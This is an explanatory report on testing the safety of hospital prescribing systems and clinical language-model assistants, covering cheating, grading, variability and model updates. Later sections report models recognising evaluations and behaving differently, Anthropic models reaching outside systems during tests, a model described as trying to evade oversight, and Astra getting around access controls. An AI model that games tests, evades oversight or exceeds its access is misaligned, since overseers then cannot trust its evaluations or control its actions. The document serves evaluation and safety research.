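The control orders are good at catching somebody who ticks "warning received" for every order. But the person entering the orders is a practising prescriber who can usually tell a lethal dose from a harmless prescription, so a dishonest one could invent warnings for the dangerous orders and report the rest truthfully.

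The excessive-alert orders do little to stop a hospital that warns too often from passing, because there are too few of them. If a hospital has 45 usable orders, 40 dangerous and five that should produce no alert, it needs 27 correct answers to reach 60%. If it stays silent on all five harmless orders, it can pass by catching 22 of the 40 dangerous ones, or 55%. If it warns about all five, it has to catch 27 of the 40, or about 68%. With every Medi-Span alert switched on, the test bench caught 94% of its dangerous orders, so a hospital that could do the same would pass easily.

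Audits could close more of these gaps, depending on what the auditors see. Holmgren and Bates write that Leapfrog audits hospitals for accuracy. Leapfrog Group's *Summary of Changes to the 2026 Leapfrog Hospital Survey* (2026) mentions a monthly check of randomly chosen hospitals, which must send documents supporting their survey answers. Documents work well for a question about billing policy, but for the ordering test, the prescriber's notes show only what the prescriber wrote down, and an auditor reading them can't tell a false note from a true one.

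A screen recording would be much better evidence. The Leapfrog Group already suggests that teams working remotely record their video meeting, but only to check their own notes. If every hospital had to keep a recording and auditors watched a random sample, inventing a warning would be much riskier. Auditors still couldn't tell from a recording whether the system on the screen was a special copy. To check that, they would have to enter a few of the orders in the live system.

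Disqualification is also a mild punishment. A hospital with suspicious answers gets the label "Incomplete Evaluation", which it would also get for running out of time, so the public can't tell the two apart. Its overall public rating for ordering safety becomes "Limited Achievement", the lowest of four. A hospital that already expects a very low rating has little to lose by cheating.

### Why the disqualification rate says little about cheating

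Less than 1% of hospitals are disqualified each year. With 1,812 hospitals taking the test in 2018, that means at most 18, and some of those simply ran out of time. It would be a mistake to conclude that hardly anyone cheats, because

$$\text{share caught} = \text{share that cheat} \times \text{chance of catching a cheat}$$

Suppose Leapfrog disqualifies 0.5% of hospitals for suspicious answers. That rate would fit equally well if 0.5% of hospitals cheated and Leapfrog caught them all, or if 10% cheated and Leapfrog caught one in twenty. Some of the disqualified hospitals may also be innocent, since a prescriber who carelessly writes down irrelevant messages could report warnings on the control orders too.

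To estimate the true rate, somebody would have to repeat the test at a random sample of hospitals, with an outside observer watching the live system. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

### Passing within the rules

A hospital can also pass without cheating or making any mistakes. One way is luck. Take a hospital whose system would catch 55% of all the orders that Leapfrog might send. On a test with 46 usable orders, it has roughly a 26% chance of reaching 60%. If it fails, it can wait 120 days and try again with different orders. Its chance of passing at least once in two attempts is

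$$1 - 0.74^2 \approx 45\%$$

without a single change to the software. This treats the orders as a purely random draw, which makes luck look somewhat more important than it is.

The rules can also give credit for warnings that do little good. The Leapfrog Group reported in March 2026 that its expert panel had found that alerts that don't interrupt the doctor, such as coloured flags, were less effective than they used to be. A hospital could therefore pass honestly even if its doctors no longer notice the flags.

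In 2010 a hospital could also get a high public rating despite a poor test result. Duke scored low in several categories but still got the second-highest overall rating, mainly because its doctors entered more than 75% of their orders by computer. The rating still combines the test result with the share of orders entered by computer, but a hospital now has to score at least 60% on the test itself to meet the standard, according to Leapfrog Group's *Prepare for CPOE Tool*.

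### Honest mistakes

The most detailed study of people taking a sentinel test was done in England. Heed and colleagues watched 20 hospital staff take ePRaSE over 13 sessions and interviewed 25, including some of the same people. Heed's thesis describes what went wrong in more detail.

Most testers had to use a copy because their hospitals restricted testing on the live system. A copy could make a hospital look worse than it was, as with the missing valproate warning, or better. One copy displayed alerts that the hospital had left off its live system because they were too hard to read. The hospital's tester thought the extra alerts would earn "a gold star" without making anyone safer.

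When an expected warning didn't appear, some testers looked for another way to produce it. One suggested checking whether the live system would allow two orders for tinzaparin, a blood thinner. Another wanted to order Depakote, a related drug, instead of the valproate in the script. These testers understandably wanted to show warnings they believed existed. But if staff double-check only the failures, they will correct mistakes that lowered the score and leave the ones that raised it, so the score will be too high even though nobody meant to cheat.

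Many systems require a reason for every antibiotic order, but the test didn't supply one. One tester typed "ePRaSE" in the box and carried on, and another asked whether to record that the order was impossible. Recording that could have given the system credit for blocking a dangerous prescription when it was only waiting for a reason.

The test also contained unintended mistakes. It misspelled appendicitis and gave one drug's route as "tablet", which is a form of medicine, not a route. Since ePRaSE includes deliberate errors and testers must follow its tasks precisely, some couldn't tell whether this error was deliberate too. The tester who had unknowingly changed daily methotrexate to weekly also entered the tablet as an ordinary oral drug, and later admitted they hadn't noticed the problem.

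When a tester corrects a planted error, as with the methotrexate, the score tends to fall, because the test records the lack of a warning as a failure. Forgetting to enter a patient's weight or diagnosis also tends to lower the score. Two testers noticed such an omission but couldn't go back to fix it, and a third had to start again twice with new patients. Mistakes that raise the score are more dangerous for patients, because they hide gaps in the system. In the clarithromycin task, for example, ePRaSE counted an unrelated message as a catch. Heed saw this kind of false credit several times.

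With 45 tasks, each wrongly credited response adds about two percentage points. Five would add 11 points, almost as much as the standard deviation between the 45 English hospitals. Nobody knows how often responses were wrongly credited in the national results, because Heed observed only a few sessions.

Most of these errors are easy to fix. A few testers worked in teams, and Heed reports that they caught each other's mistakes, including a possible confusion between 500 grams and 500 milligrams of paracetamol. Clearer tasks and a more specific answer form would also help. Cheating needs separate remedies, because these changes would not stop a hospital that wanted to cheat, and a harsher penalty for cheating would not help someone who had misread a dose.

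### Should testers know what each task is for?

ePRaSE doesn't tell testers which danger a task contains, in order to prevent gaming. Its users disagreed about whether that was wise.

One wanted testers to be told what the test was checking, because otherwise they have to guess which messages matter. If the tester with the clarithromycin task had known it was about the interaction with simvastatin, they could easily have dismissed the unrelated message about the length of the antibiotic course. Others saw no reason to cheat, since hospitals take the test to improve their own systems. The published results also leave out the names of hospitals and vendors, so a low score doesn't embarrass anyone.

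Another participant worried that testers who knew the reason for each task would guess the answer. Even honest testers could do this. A pharmacist who has spent years configuring a system may be sure that it warns about a particular drug interaction, and might record the warning without looking closely at the screen.

Hiding the purpose of each task didn't stop many of the informatics pharmacists from trying to work out what it was testing and how their system would respond. One group of four compared the exercise to a "pub quiz". So the secrecy caused confusion but gave only limited protection.

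Leapfrog's answer form is a better compromise. Its questions name a specific danger but don't reveal whether a warning is the right answer. In the practice test, the same question appears for citalopram with metoclopramide, which should produce a warning, and for the two laxatives, which should not. ePRaSE could use such questions too, ideally after the tester has written down everything that appeared on the screen. An expert could still guess many of the answers, so a test with more at stake would also need recordings or an observer.

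(A language model may itself recognise that it is being tested, which is a separate problem.)

### What happened after a bad rating

Holmgren and Bates used Leapfrog's ratings to study how hospitals respond to the test. In 2017 Leapfrog introduced sharp cutoffs. A score of at least 50% earned the label "Full Demonstration of Safety Standards", a score from 30% to just under 50% earned "Substantial Demonstration", and anything lower earned "Some Demonstration". A hospital with 35 usable orders would get the top label with 18 correct responses (51%) but the second label with 17 (49%).

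Holmgren and Bates used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. Hospitals whose scores differ by one order should be very similar, and luck could easily have put either one on the other side of the cutoff. If the hospitals just below it then improve more, the label is the most likely reason. Hospitals with an unlucky score also tend to do better the next time whatever they do, but that should affect both sides about equally.

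The hospitals with the lower label did improve more between 2017 and 2018. The table shows how many percentage points more, with 95% intervals:

| Score | Extra improvement | After adjusting for hospital traits |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 8.44 (0.09 to 16.80) | 9.19 (0.36 to 18.02) |
| Basic checks | 8.71 (1.67 to 18.73) | 8.80 (2.14 to 15.44) |
| Advanced checks | 6.15 (−9.11 to 26.83) | 8.73 (−8.23 to 31.31) |

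The overall effect is probably real, but the lower end of the interval is practically zero. The size of the effect is very uncertain, mainly because only hospitals near the line provide much information about it. If scores followed a bell curve, only about 240 of the 1,183 hospitals were within five points of the line. A simpler regression gave a smaller difference of 4.71 points, with a narrower interval of 1.53 to 7.89.

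Holmgren and Bates also ran the analysis in 60 different ways, and 57 gave a statistically significant result, so the finding doesn't depend on one choice of method. These aren't independent confirmations, because all the versions used the same hospitals. More convincingly, Holmgren and Bates found no jump when they pretended the cutoff was somewhere else.

The study attributes the improvement to better basic checks, but the evidence for that is weak. Only the basic checks improved by a statistically significant amount, but the two adjusted estimates are nearly the same, at 8.80 and 8.73 points. The interval for advanced checks is so wide that they could have improved much more than the basic ones, or got worse. Hospitals plausibly started with basic checks, since these are easier to switch on within a year, but the study doesn't show that they did.

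### Did hospitals push their scores over the line?

If many hospitals had cheated just enough to get the top label, there would be unusually few scores right below 50% and unusually many right above it. Holmgren and Bates tested for such bunching in the 2017 scores and found none.

This means little unless hospitals knew the cutoff. Before 2017, Leapfrog used a different formula without sharp cutoffs, but the 50% target was public before anyone could take the new test. Leapfrog Group's *2017 Leapfrog Hospital Survey* (2017), released on 1 April, two weeks before the test opened on 15 April, told hospitals to show that their systems could alert doctors to at least 50% of common serious prescribing errors. It also directed them to more information about scoring on Leapfrog's website. Duke's staff had already described a 50% standard in 2010. Hospitals could therefore have known what to aim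 for, though perhaps not the exact labels for scores on either side of the target.

The absence of bunching is some evidence against one kind of cheating, in which staff count their warnings and add one or two to reach the cutoff. It is much weaker evidence against other kinds. A hospital that invents warnings has no reason to stop at 51%, and one that switches on every alert would probably score far above the cutoff. Hospitals also had little time to get used to the new orders and ratings in 2017. Leapfrog has the scores to test for bunching at today's 60% mark, which would be more informative because hospitals now have much more experience with the test and its public ratings.

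### Safer, or just better at the test?

A rise in a hospital's score can exaggerate the gain in safety even if the hospital didn't cheat. Suppose it missed a dangerous pair of drugs in the test. It could write a rule for that pair, which would protect only the patients who would have received both drugs, or switch on its database's warnings for all severe interactions, which would also protect patients from many combinations that weren't in the test. Either repair would add the same amount to the score if the pair came up again.

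Several facts suggest that hospitals repaired more than the specific orders they had missed. Leapfrog doesn't disclose most of the missed orders, so a hospital with a bad score usually has to look at a whole category of alerts. It does disclose missed fatal orders, but the early tests contained fewer than two of these per hospital. If that was still true in 2017, repairing two of them would have added at most about six points on a test with 35 orders, and only if both came up again. Leapfrog also disclosed missed fatal orders to hospitals on both sides of the cutoff.

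Holmgren and Bates also found no evidence that the hospitals with the lower label started producing more needless warnings on the test's harmless orders. At the time, these warnings didn't reduce the overall score, so a hospital that cared only about its rating would have had no reason to avoid them. But the test has only a few harmless orders, so the study could have missed a modest increase.

InformationWeek's *CPOE Systems Fail Leapfrog Test* reports that, in the test's early years, 94% of the 102 hospitals that retook it after six months improved. If nothing had changed, only about half should have done better the second time. Leah Binder of Leapfrog visited four of these hospitals and learned that they had brought pharmacists and doctors together to reconsider their automatic alerts. These hospitals seem to have done real work on their systems, although four is a small sample and Binder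 runs the organisation behind the test.

However, detection of potentially fatal orders appeared to drop when the test changed in 2017, which suggests that hospitals had been fixing the particular orders that Leapfrog disclosed. Hospitals probably both fix the disclosed orders one by one and improve other alerts more broadly.

The test's developers changed some of the drug scenarios again for 2026, which would let Leapfrog compare how the same hospitals do on old and new orders of the same type and difficulty. If experienced hospitals did much better on the old orders while newcomers did equally well on both, part of the experienced hospitals' improvement would have come from learning the test.

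## What changes when the system is a language model?

A sentinel test of a language model has to repeat each case many times, because the answer may change from one run to the next. Somebody also has to grade the free-text answers, and the results no longer apply when the supplier changes the model. The model may recognise the test and behave differently. If it can act without a person's approval, an order for a fictitious patient could reach a real pharmacy.

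### How many runs does a case need?

Suppose that a hospital assistant built on a language model fails to warn about daily methotrexate 2% of the time. A tester who enters the case once will almost certainly see the warning and record a pass. In *n* runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

$$1-(1-0.02)^n$$

That is 18% for 10 runs and 64% for 50. Reaching 95% takes 149 runs.

A clean result also leaves room for failures. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which *n* clean runs would happen only 5% of the time:

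$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so } p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 150 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2%. After 10, it could be as high as about 26% (the shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of runs gives 30%, but it is less accurate for small numbers of runs). Pooling different cases doesn't solve this problem. If 46 cases each pass three times, the average failure rate is probably below about 2%, but any one of them could still fail more than half the time.

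Real systems do vary this much from run to run. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave patients' coded records to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and asked it to find medication problems. They ran it ten times per patient. If it flagged a patient at first, it did so again 96.4% of the time. If it flagged nothing at first, it flagged nothing again only 62.9% of the time. A harmless control case that passes once could therefore easily cause a false alarm on the next run, so testers need to repeat the harmless cases as well as the dangerous ones. The quality of the full answers varied more than the flags did, and was highly consistent for only 14.2% of patients.

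Part of the variation depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For 32% of the requests, the model refused under some combinations and helped under others. When only the seed varied, the share ranged from 5.1% to 23.6%, depending on the temperature. A tester who turns the temperature down to get repeatable results would be testing a different configuration from the one the doctors use.

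Overall scores also vary when the same test is repeated. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models back up clinical claims with quotations, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 60.3%, 68.8% and 66.7% in three identical rounds. A hospital whose score rose eight points between two annual tests might credit its repairs when nothing had improved.

More runs can't replace more cases, though. If the system nearly always passes some cases and nearly always fails the others, running 46 cases ten times each adds almost no information about dangers outside the test. The margin of error on a score of 65% stays close to the 14 points of a single run, whereas 460 independent answers would reduce it to about four. The hospital should also look at each case's failure rate. A 65% score could mean that the system catches every danger 65% of the time or that it always catches the same 65% of dangers, and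 these problems need different repairs.

### Who grades the answers?

A language model might respond to a potentially fatal order for daily methotrexate in arthritis by calling daily dosing "less usual" and suggesting a review at the next appointment. Somebody then has to decide whether that counts as catching the error.

The choice of what counts as detection can greatly change the result. The system that Normand and colleagues tested raised a concern about every patient who had a medication problem, so its detection rate would have been 100% if they had recorded only whether it raised a concern. But it identified all the problems and proposed the right remedy in only 46.9% of patients.

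Expert raters can judge such differences, but they are slow and they disagree. In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026) assigned five physicians to each of 772 simulated cases. The physicians worked separately, without seeing the tool's advice, and chose between immediate care, a routine appointment and self-care. Their most common choice became the correct answer, and ties generally went to the more urgent option. Since the tool had to choose from the same three options, nobody had to interpret its prose to calculate the main results. The tie rule is cautious, but it makes the tool more likely to be marked as not urgent enough. The researchers had to reassign 332 cases because reviewers ran out of time.

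A rater who sees the system's answer first may lean towards it, an effect called anchoring. One clinician reviewed all of the NHS patients with the system's output on the screen. Normand and colleagues calculated from how often the system repeated its own verdicts that it should have matched an independent reviewer on at most 87.8% of patients, but it matched this clinician on 95.7%. They regard the gap as a measure of anchoring.

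A fixed rubric narrows the judgement. For daily methotrexate, it could require the assistant to say that daily dosing is wrong for arthritis, to give the normal interval as a week, and not to draft the daily order. But a reply could meet all three requirements and still recommend a dangerous weekly dose, so the rubric also needs an open question about any other hazard.

Raters who grade each reply separately can miss contradictions between runs. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) describes two answers from the same Claude model about the encrypted web protocol HTTPS. Both scored at least 9 for quality, but one listed two guarantees and the other presented one as the only guarantee.

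The third option is a *model grader*, a second language model that applies the rubric. Human grading is hardly practical for repeated runs. Running 46 cases 149 times produces 6,854 replies, which would take a person 114 hours to read at a minute each.

Model graders can be very consistent, but a consistent grader can still be wrong. In the NHS study, the grader's scores for the same output varied about five times less than the system's own results did between runs. *The Instability of Safety* found that replacing one model grader with another changed the share of unstable requests from 32% to 27.3%. The agreement between the two graders had a kappa of 0.62, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Kappa is more informative here than percentage agreement because two graders who each passed 95% of replies at random would still agree on 90.5% of them.

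Small grading errors matter a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose that 2% of replies are unsafe, and that the grader misses 5% of those and wrongly fails 1% of the safe ones. It would report failures in

$$0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.01 \approx 2.9\%$$

of replies, and about a third of these would be false alarms. A person could check all 200 or so reported failures in an afternoon. The roughly seven unsafe replies that the grader passed would be much harder to find, since a random sample of 200 passes would most likely contain none of them. A better check is to mix replies that experts already know to be unsafe into the grader's work and count how many it catches, which amounts to a sentinel test of the grader.

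### The same danger in other words

A prescriber taking the Leapfrog test enters the drug, dose and frequency in set fields. Doctors can ask a language model for the same prescription in many ways. One might write "MTX 7.5 od" (*od* is British shorthand for once daily), and another might ask for a repeat of the patient's usual arthritis tablets, one each morning. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) cites research in which paraphrases and small wording changes made models' output substantially less stable.

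Spreading the runs over many phrasings is therefore better than repeating one. Suppose a hospital has time for 150 runs of the methotrexate case, and the assistant always misses the drug's abbreviation. If all 150 runs use the full drug name, they may all pass. If the hospital instead runs 15 phrasings ten times each, and one uses the abbreviation, that phrasing would fail all ten runs and the staff would know what to fix.

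The danger may also emerge only during a conversation. Patwardhan and colleagues used a second language model to play the patient, which disclosed facts only in response to the tool's questions. A tool that never asked about chest pain would miss it, a weakness that a written summary containing all the facts would have hidden. The simulated patient sometimes revealed how urgent the case was, and the researchers removed those passages before the physicians read the transcripts.

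Long conversations have more places for something to go wrong. In its standard safety tests, OpenAI scores a model's last reply, but in simulated conversations for GPT-5.4 Thinking it checked every reply and reported the share that complied with its policies. That share can look reassuring when many conversations contain a failure. If 2% of replies are unsafe and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 replies has a

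$$1-0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

chance of containing at least one. A sentinel test should report both figures.

Test conversations should also be about as long as real ones. OpenAI recommends this for models that work on a task for a long time, after incidents led it to pause internal use of one such model. It turned the incidents into test cases and found that better results on those cases led to safer behaviour in use. This supports basing cases on real incidents, as Leapfrog does, though the evidence comes from the company that built the model.

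### When do the results expire?

A supplier's update can quickly make test results outdated. GPT-5.6 went live on 9 July 2026, according to Forkast, and OpenAI published new safety results for an August update to it. If a hospital tested its assistant in July and received the update automatically, its results would have applied to an old version within weeks.

A model's name doesn't identify the version tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores published at launch. Nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI also corrected the model's results on a health benchmark because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly.

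Sometimes a different model answers the request. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a news report, describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in one testing firm's index, mostly science questions. If questions about lethal drug doses trigger this more often than ordinary questions do, a sentinel test could mostly measure the older model while the doctors mostly use the newer one. The test record should therefore include which model produced each reply, if the supplier discloses it.

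None of these examples comes from a hospital, and in each one a supplier or tester publicly reported the change. A site could detect an unannounced change only through its own tests.

Patwardhan and colleagues locked their tool before the test and named the exact release of its model, GPT-5.4 mini of 17 March 2026. Fixing the version this way helps for a while, but suppliers eventually withdraw old versions, so the site still has to retest at some point. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform at Stanford's hospitals that applies language models to patient records. For each automated task, the team keeps a set of cases with answers approved by clinicians, and reruns them whenever a supplier updates or withdraws the model. The team also periodically pulls some of the same records from the hospital's database again and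 compares them with the originals. This would reveal a renamed field or broken link even if the model had not changed.

To detect unannounced changes, a site could run a short test every night. If the test ran 46 cases once each and the system normally failed 2% of them, an alarm set at four or more failures would go off by chance on about 1.3% of nights, or five times a year. If an update raised the failure rate to 10%, the alarm would go off on 69% of nights, so the staff would probably know within a day or two. They could then run the full test to find out which dangers the system had started to miss.

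### Can a model recognise a test?

*Test recognition* is when a model detects that it is being tested. One way to measure it is to ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use, as *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did with 12 models and 746 transcripts. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would correctly rank the test as more likely to be a test 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound on test recognition, because a model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the possibility unprompted.

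Researchers also look for mentions of testing in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. These are some of the rates in the GPT-6 Astra card:

| Task | Model | Written reasoning mentions a test |
|---|---|---|
| Real coding tasks, replayed | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Real coding tasks, replayed | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
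| Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% to 50.6%, depending on reasoning effort |

Other tests produce much lower rates. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Nor does the rate rise with every release. Forkast reports that Apollo, a company that tests models for deception, found 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. (That GPT-5.5 figure is well above the one in the table, which is another sign that these rates belong to a particular version and test.)

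Reasoning about grading or oversight is rare in ordinary use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that OpenAI found it in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies it sampled.

Counting written mentions probably misses some cases in which a model recognizes a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six openly available models. A simple classifier could separate test questions from real conversations in all six, yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on an honesty test gave no sign of recognition. The classifier may have relied partly on differences in style, so its success doesn't prove that the models had concluded they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports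 internal signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of test transcripts. In 6.5% of turns, those signs appeared without any mention in the text.

### Does recognition change the answers?

Recognition matters for a sentinel test only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. If the model recognises a share *r* of the cases, the test overstates safety by

$$r \times (\text{safe rate when it recognises the test} - \text{safe rate when it does not})$$

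If a model scores 20 percentage points higher on the cases it recognises as tests than on the others, recognising 10% of the cases would inflate its score by two points, and recognising half would inflate it by ten.

Some experiments have found that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Bharadwaj describes work by the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute in which newer openly available models' stated recognition of a test made them look safer than they were.

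Other researchers have found that recognising a test has little effect on a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests, and another in which saying that they recognised a test had limited influence on models' behaviour. It also points out that this research has been done only in English. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests much more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. On OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. Mentioning tests doesn't explain this difference, because the reduction was about 57% when OpenAI counted only the tasks on which neither model mentioned one.

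The effect can also go in the other direction. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if nothing real seems to be at stake. The kind of test the model thinks it is taking also seems to matter. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with risky requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of ability than when it described a test of limits. An assistant that took the methotrexate case for an exercise in following instructions might therefore write the order, and the hospital would get too low a score.

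Almost all of this evidence concerns deception, sabotage or harmful requests rather than mistakes by tired doctors. The effect may be smaller for drug orders, because a model that doesn't connect the dose with the diagnosis can't warn about the dose even if it recognises that it is being tested. This is a guess, as nobody has measured the effect for drug orders.

Some testers have already decided that certain results are unusable because the model recognized the test. Anthropic withheld full results on three extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because its output had often mentioned that the scenarios were tests, according to the company's explanation quoted in Willison (2025). Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess one of Anthropic's models for the same reason.

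### Do realistic cases help?

Realistic cases are probably harder for the model to recognize as tests, but the right details have to be realistic. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. For a hospital, this suggests that a request a doctor might make at that point would help more than an elaborate life story for the fictitious patient. Real records are long and full of irrelevant facts, so a short, tidy record with one fatal contradiction looks like an exam question.

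Real conversations are the most realistic test material. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, proposes replaying past conversations with a new model in place of the old one. For Astra, OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks and asked another model to pick the real version from each pair. It picked the replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra also mentioned tests far less often in the replays than in Apollo's scenarios, though the tasks were so different that realism may not be the only reason. The rate was lower still in the original conversations, which came from several models, at 0.76%, so the replays were still more recognisable as tests than real use was.

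Replays, like silent trials, include few dangerous cases because such cases are rare. A hospital could combine replay with seeding by taking a real record, removing everything that identifies the patient and changing one fact so that a routine order becomes dangerous. This needs the same care with privacy as any other use of patient data. OpenAI removed identifying details from the ChatGPT conversations it replayed and used only conversations from people who had allowed it.

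The hospital could then measure how recognisable its cases are, which Li and colleagues recommend reporting alongside the safety results. Staff could mix transcripts of sentinel cases and ordinary use, then ask the model to tell them apart. If it did little better than chance, a good safety score would be unlikely to result from recognising the tests. The ordinary transcripts should come from the same model if possible, because Li and colleagues found that how much a transcript looked like a test varied with the model that wrote it, regardless of content.

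### When the system can act

An *agent* is a language-model system that uses other programs to carry out tasks with little supervision. During a test, an agent could order a drug, book a blood test, write to the patient's family doctor and submit a bill before the tester finished reading its first message. If the fictitious patient had measles, the agent might also report the case to the public health authorities.

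Tests of agents have already affected outsiders. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic with a model that sometimes tries to evade oversight*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had reached the live systems of other organisations. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet. It later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about behaviour in cybersecurity tests. A hospital can't infer much about its own risk from a rate of one incident in 47,000 runs, but it could have a similar misunderstanding about which systems are connected.

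The safest way to run the test is on a copy of the system with no outside connections. The agent still needs responses from the pharmacy, the laboratory and the billing office, so these have to be simulated, and the simulation may be unconvincing. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra using other language models to simulate every tool. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that it was in a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. The institute couldn't tell how much this influenced Astra's actions.

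A hospital can make the test harder to recognise by using the live system and stopping each action at the last step. The pharmacy's computer would accept the order and return its normal confirmation, but hold the order instead of sending it to a pharmacist. The receiving systems need a list of the fictitious patients, and the agent must not have access to it. A patient named "Test" or a record number from a reserved range would reveal that the case is fictitious. The receiving systems should also be what blocks the action, because an instruction to the agent may not be enough. In OpenAI's replays, Astra occasionally got around an application's access controls to finish a task.

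This arrangement fails if the staff overlook one connection, so it suits actions that somebody can reverse, such as a draft letter or a booking. Orders that could lead to a real dose should be tested in the disconnected copy, even if the agent is more likely to recognise the test there.

Cleaning up takes longer than cancelling an order. Staff need to log everything the agent did and check each connected system for leftover appointments, messages, charges and entries in disease registers. They also have to delete the case from any documents or saved conversations that the assistant can search. Otherwise the assistant might retrieve the fictitious patient's daily methotrexate order months later and treat it as an example of how the hospital prescribes the drug.

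## What have tests of live AI products found?

Tests of live AI products have found serious errors at rates from about 3% of cases to more than half. The rate depends on the product, who chose the questions, what form the answer had to take, and whether the testers used the same website or app as the public. None of the studies described here ran the same set of sentinel cases on one product at many sites, so they can't show how much local configuration matters.

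Testers can type questions into a product's website or app, as a doctor or patient would, or write a program that sends them through the *developer interface* (API), which companies normally use to build a model into their own software. A program can send thousands of questions overnight, but it may bypass the instructions, filters and on-screen warnings that ordinary users get.

### Clinical chatbots

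The comparison that drew the most attention appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026. Researchers at NYU Langone Health tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products that answer doctors' questions by searching medical literature. Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that the researchers had no API for these products and typed in every question by hand.

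The test used 500 multiple-choice questions on medical knowledge, 500 conversation-based questions from a benchmark OpenAI released, and 100 questions that NYU doctors had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT. Asking both products each question once takes 2,200 entries, or about 73 hours at two minutes each. Both products did worse on all three sets than GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the general models named in eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

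OpenEvidence objected that general models may have learned the published benchmarks' answers in training, but that can't explain the result on the 100 NYU questions, which were not public. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that three doctors from a pool of 12 rated each answer to those questions without knowing which product had written it. OpenEvidence also complained that NYU had not explained how it selected the questions and that NYU was developing its own clinical model. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, thought that doctors' ratings would favour general models because these write more fluently. The main result is a ranking of the products, and even the top-ranked one could give dangerous answers.

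Three days after the paper appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers, who published the opposite result less than two weeks later. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), doctors rated OpenEvidence above GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five measures, including accuracy. The more than 600 questions all came from OpenEvidence's own users. The company supplied them, helped collect the data and paid the doctors.

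The company's involvement may explain the reversal. Jean Feng of the University of California, San Francisco, who led the second study, suggested that the choice of questions could also explain it. NYU's doctors tended to ask short questions, while OpenEvidence's users asked far longer ones. A product can do well on one style of question and badly on another, so a hospital should write its sentinel cases the way its own doctors write.

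### The same products by hand and by program

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, came closer to a sentinel test because they measured how often the advice could seriously harm a patient. They started with 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and changed details to hide the patients' identities. They also wrote ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice. At least three doctors rated every plausible action in each case. An error counted as severe only if all the raters agreed that it was.

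In the July 2026 version, four clinical products (OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health) made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the 20 other language models. The differences between the four clinical products were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 100 underlying cases. If a product failed five out of 100 independent cases, its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

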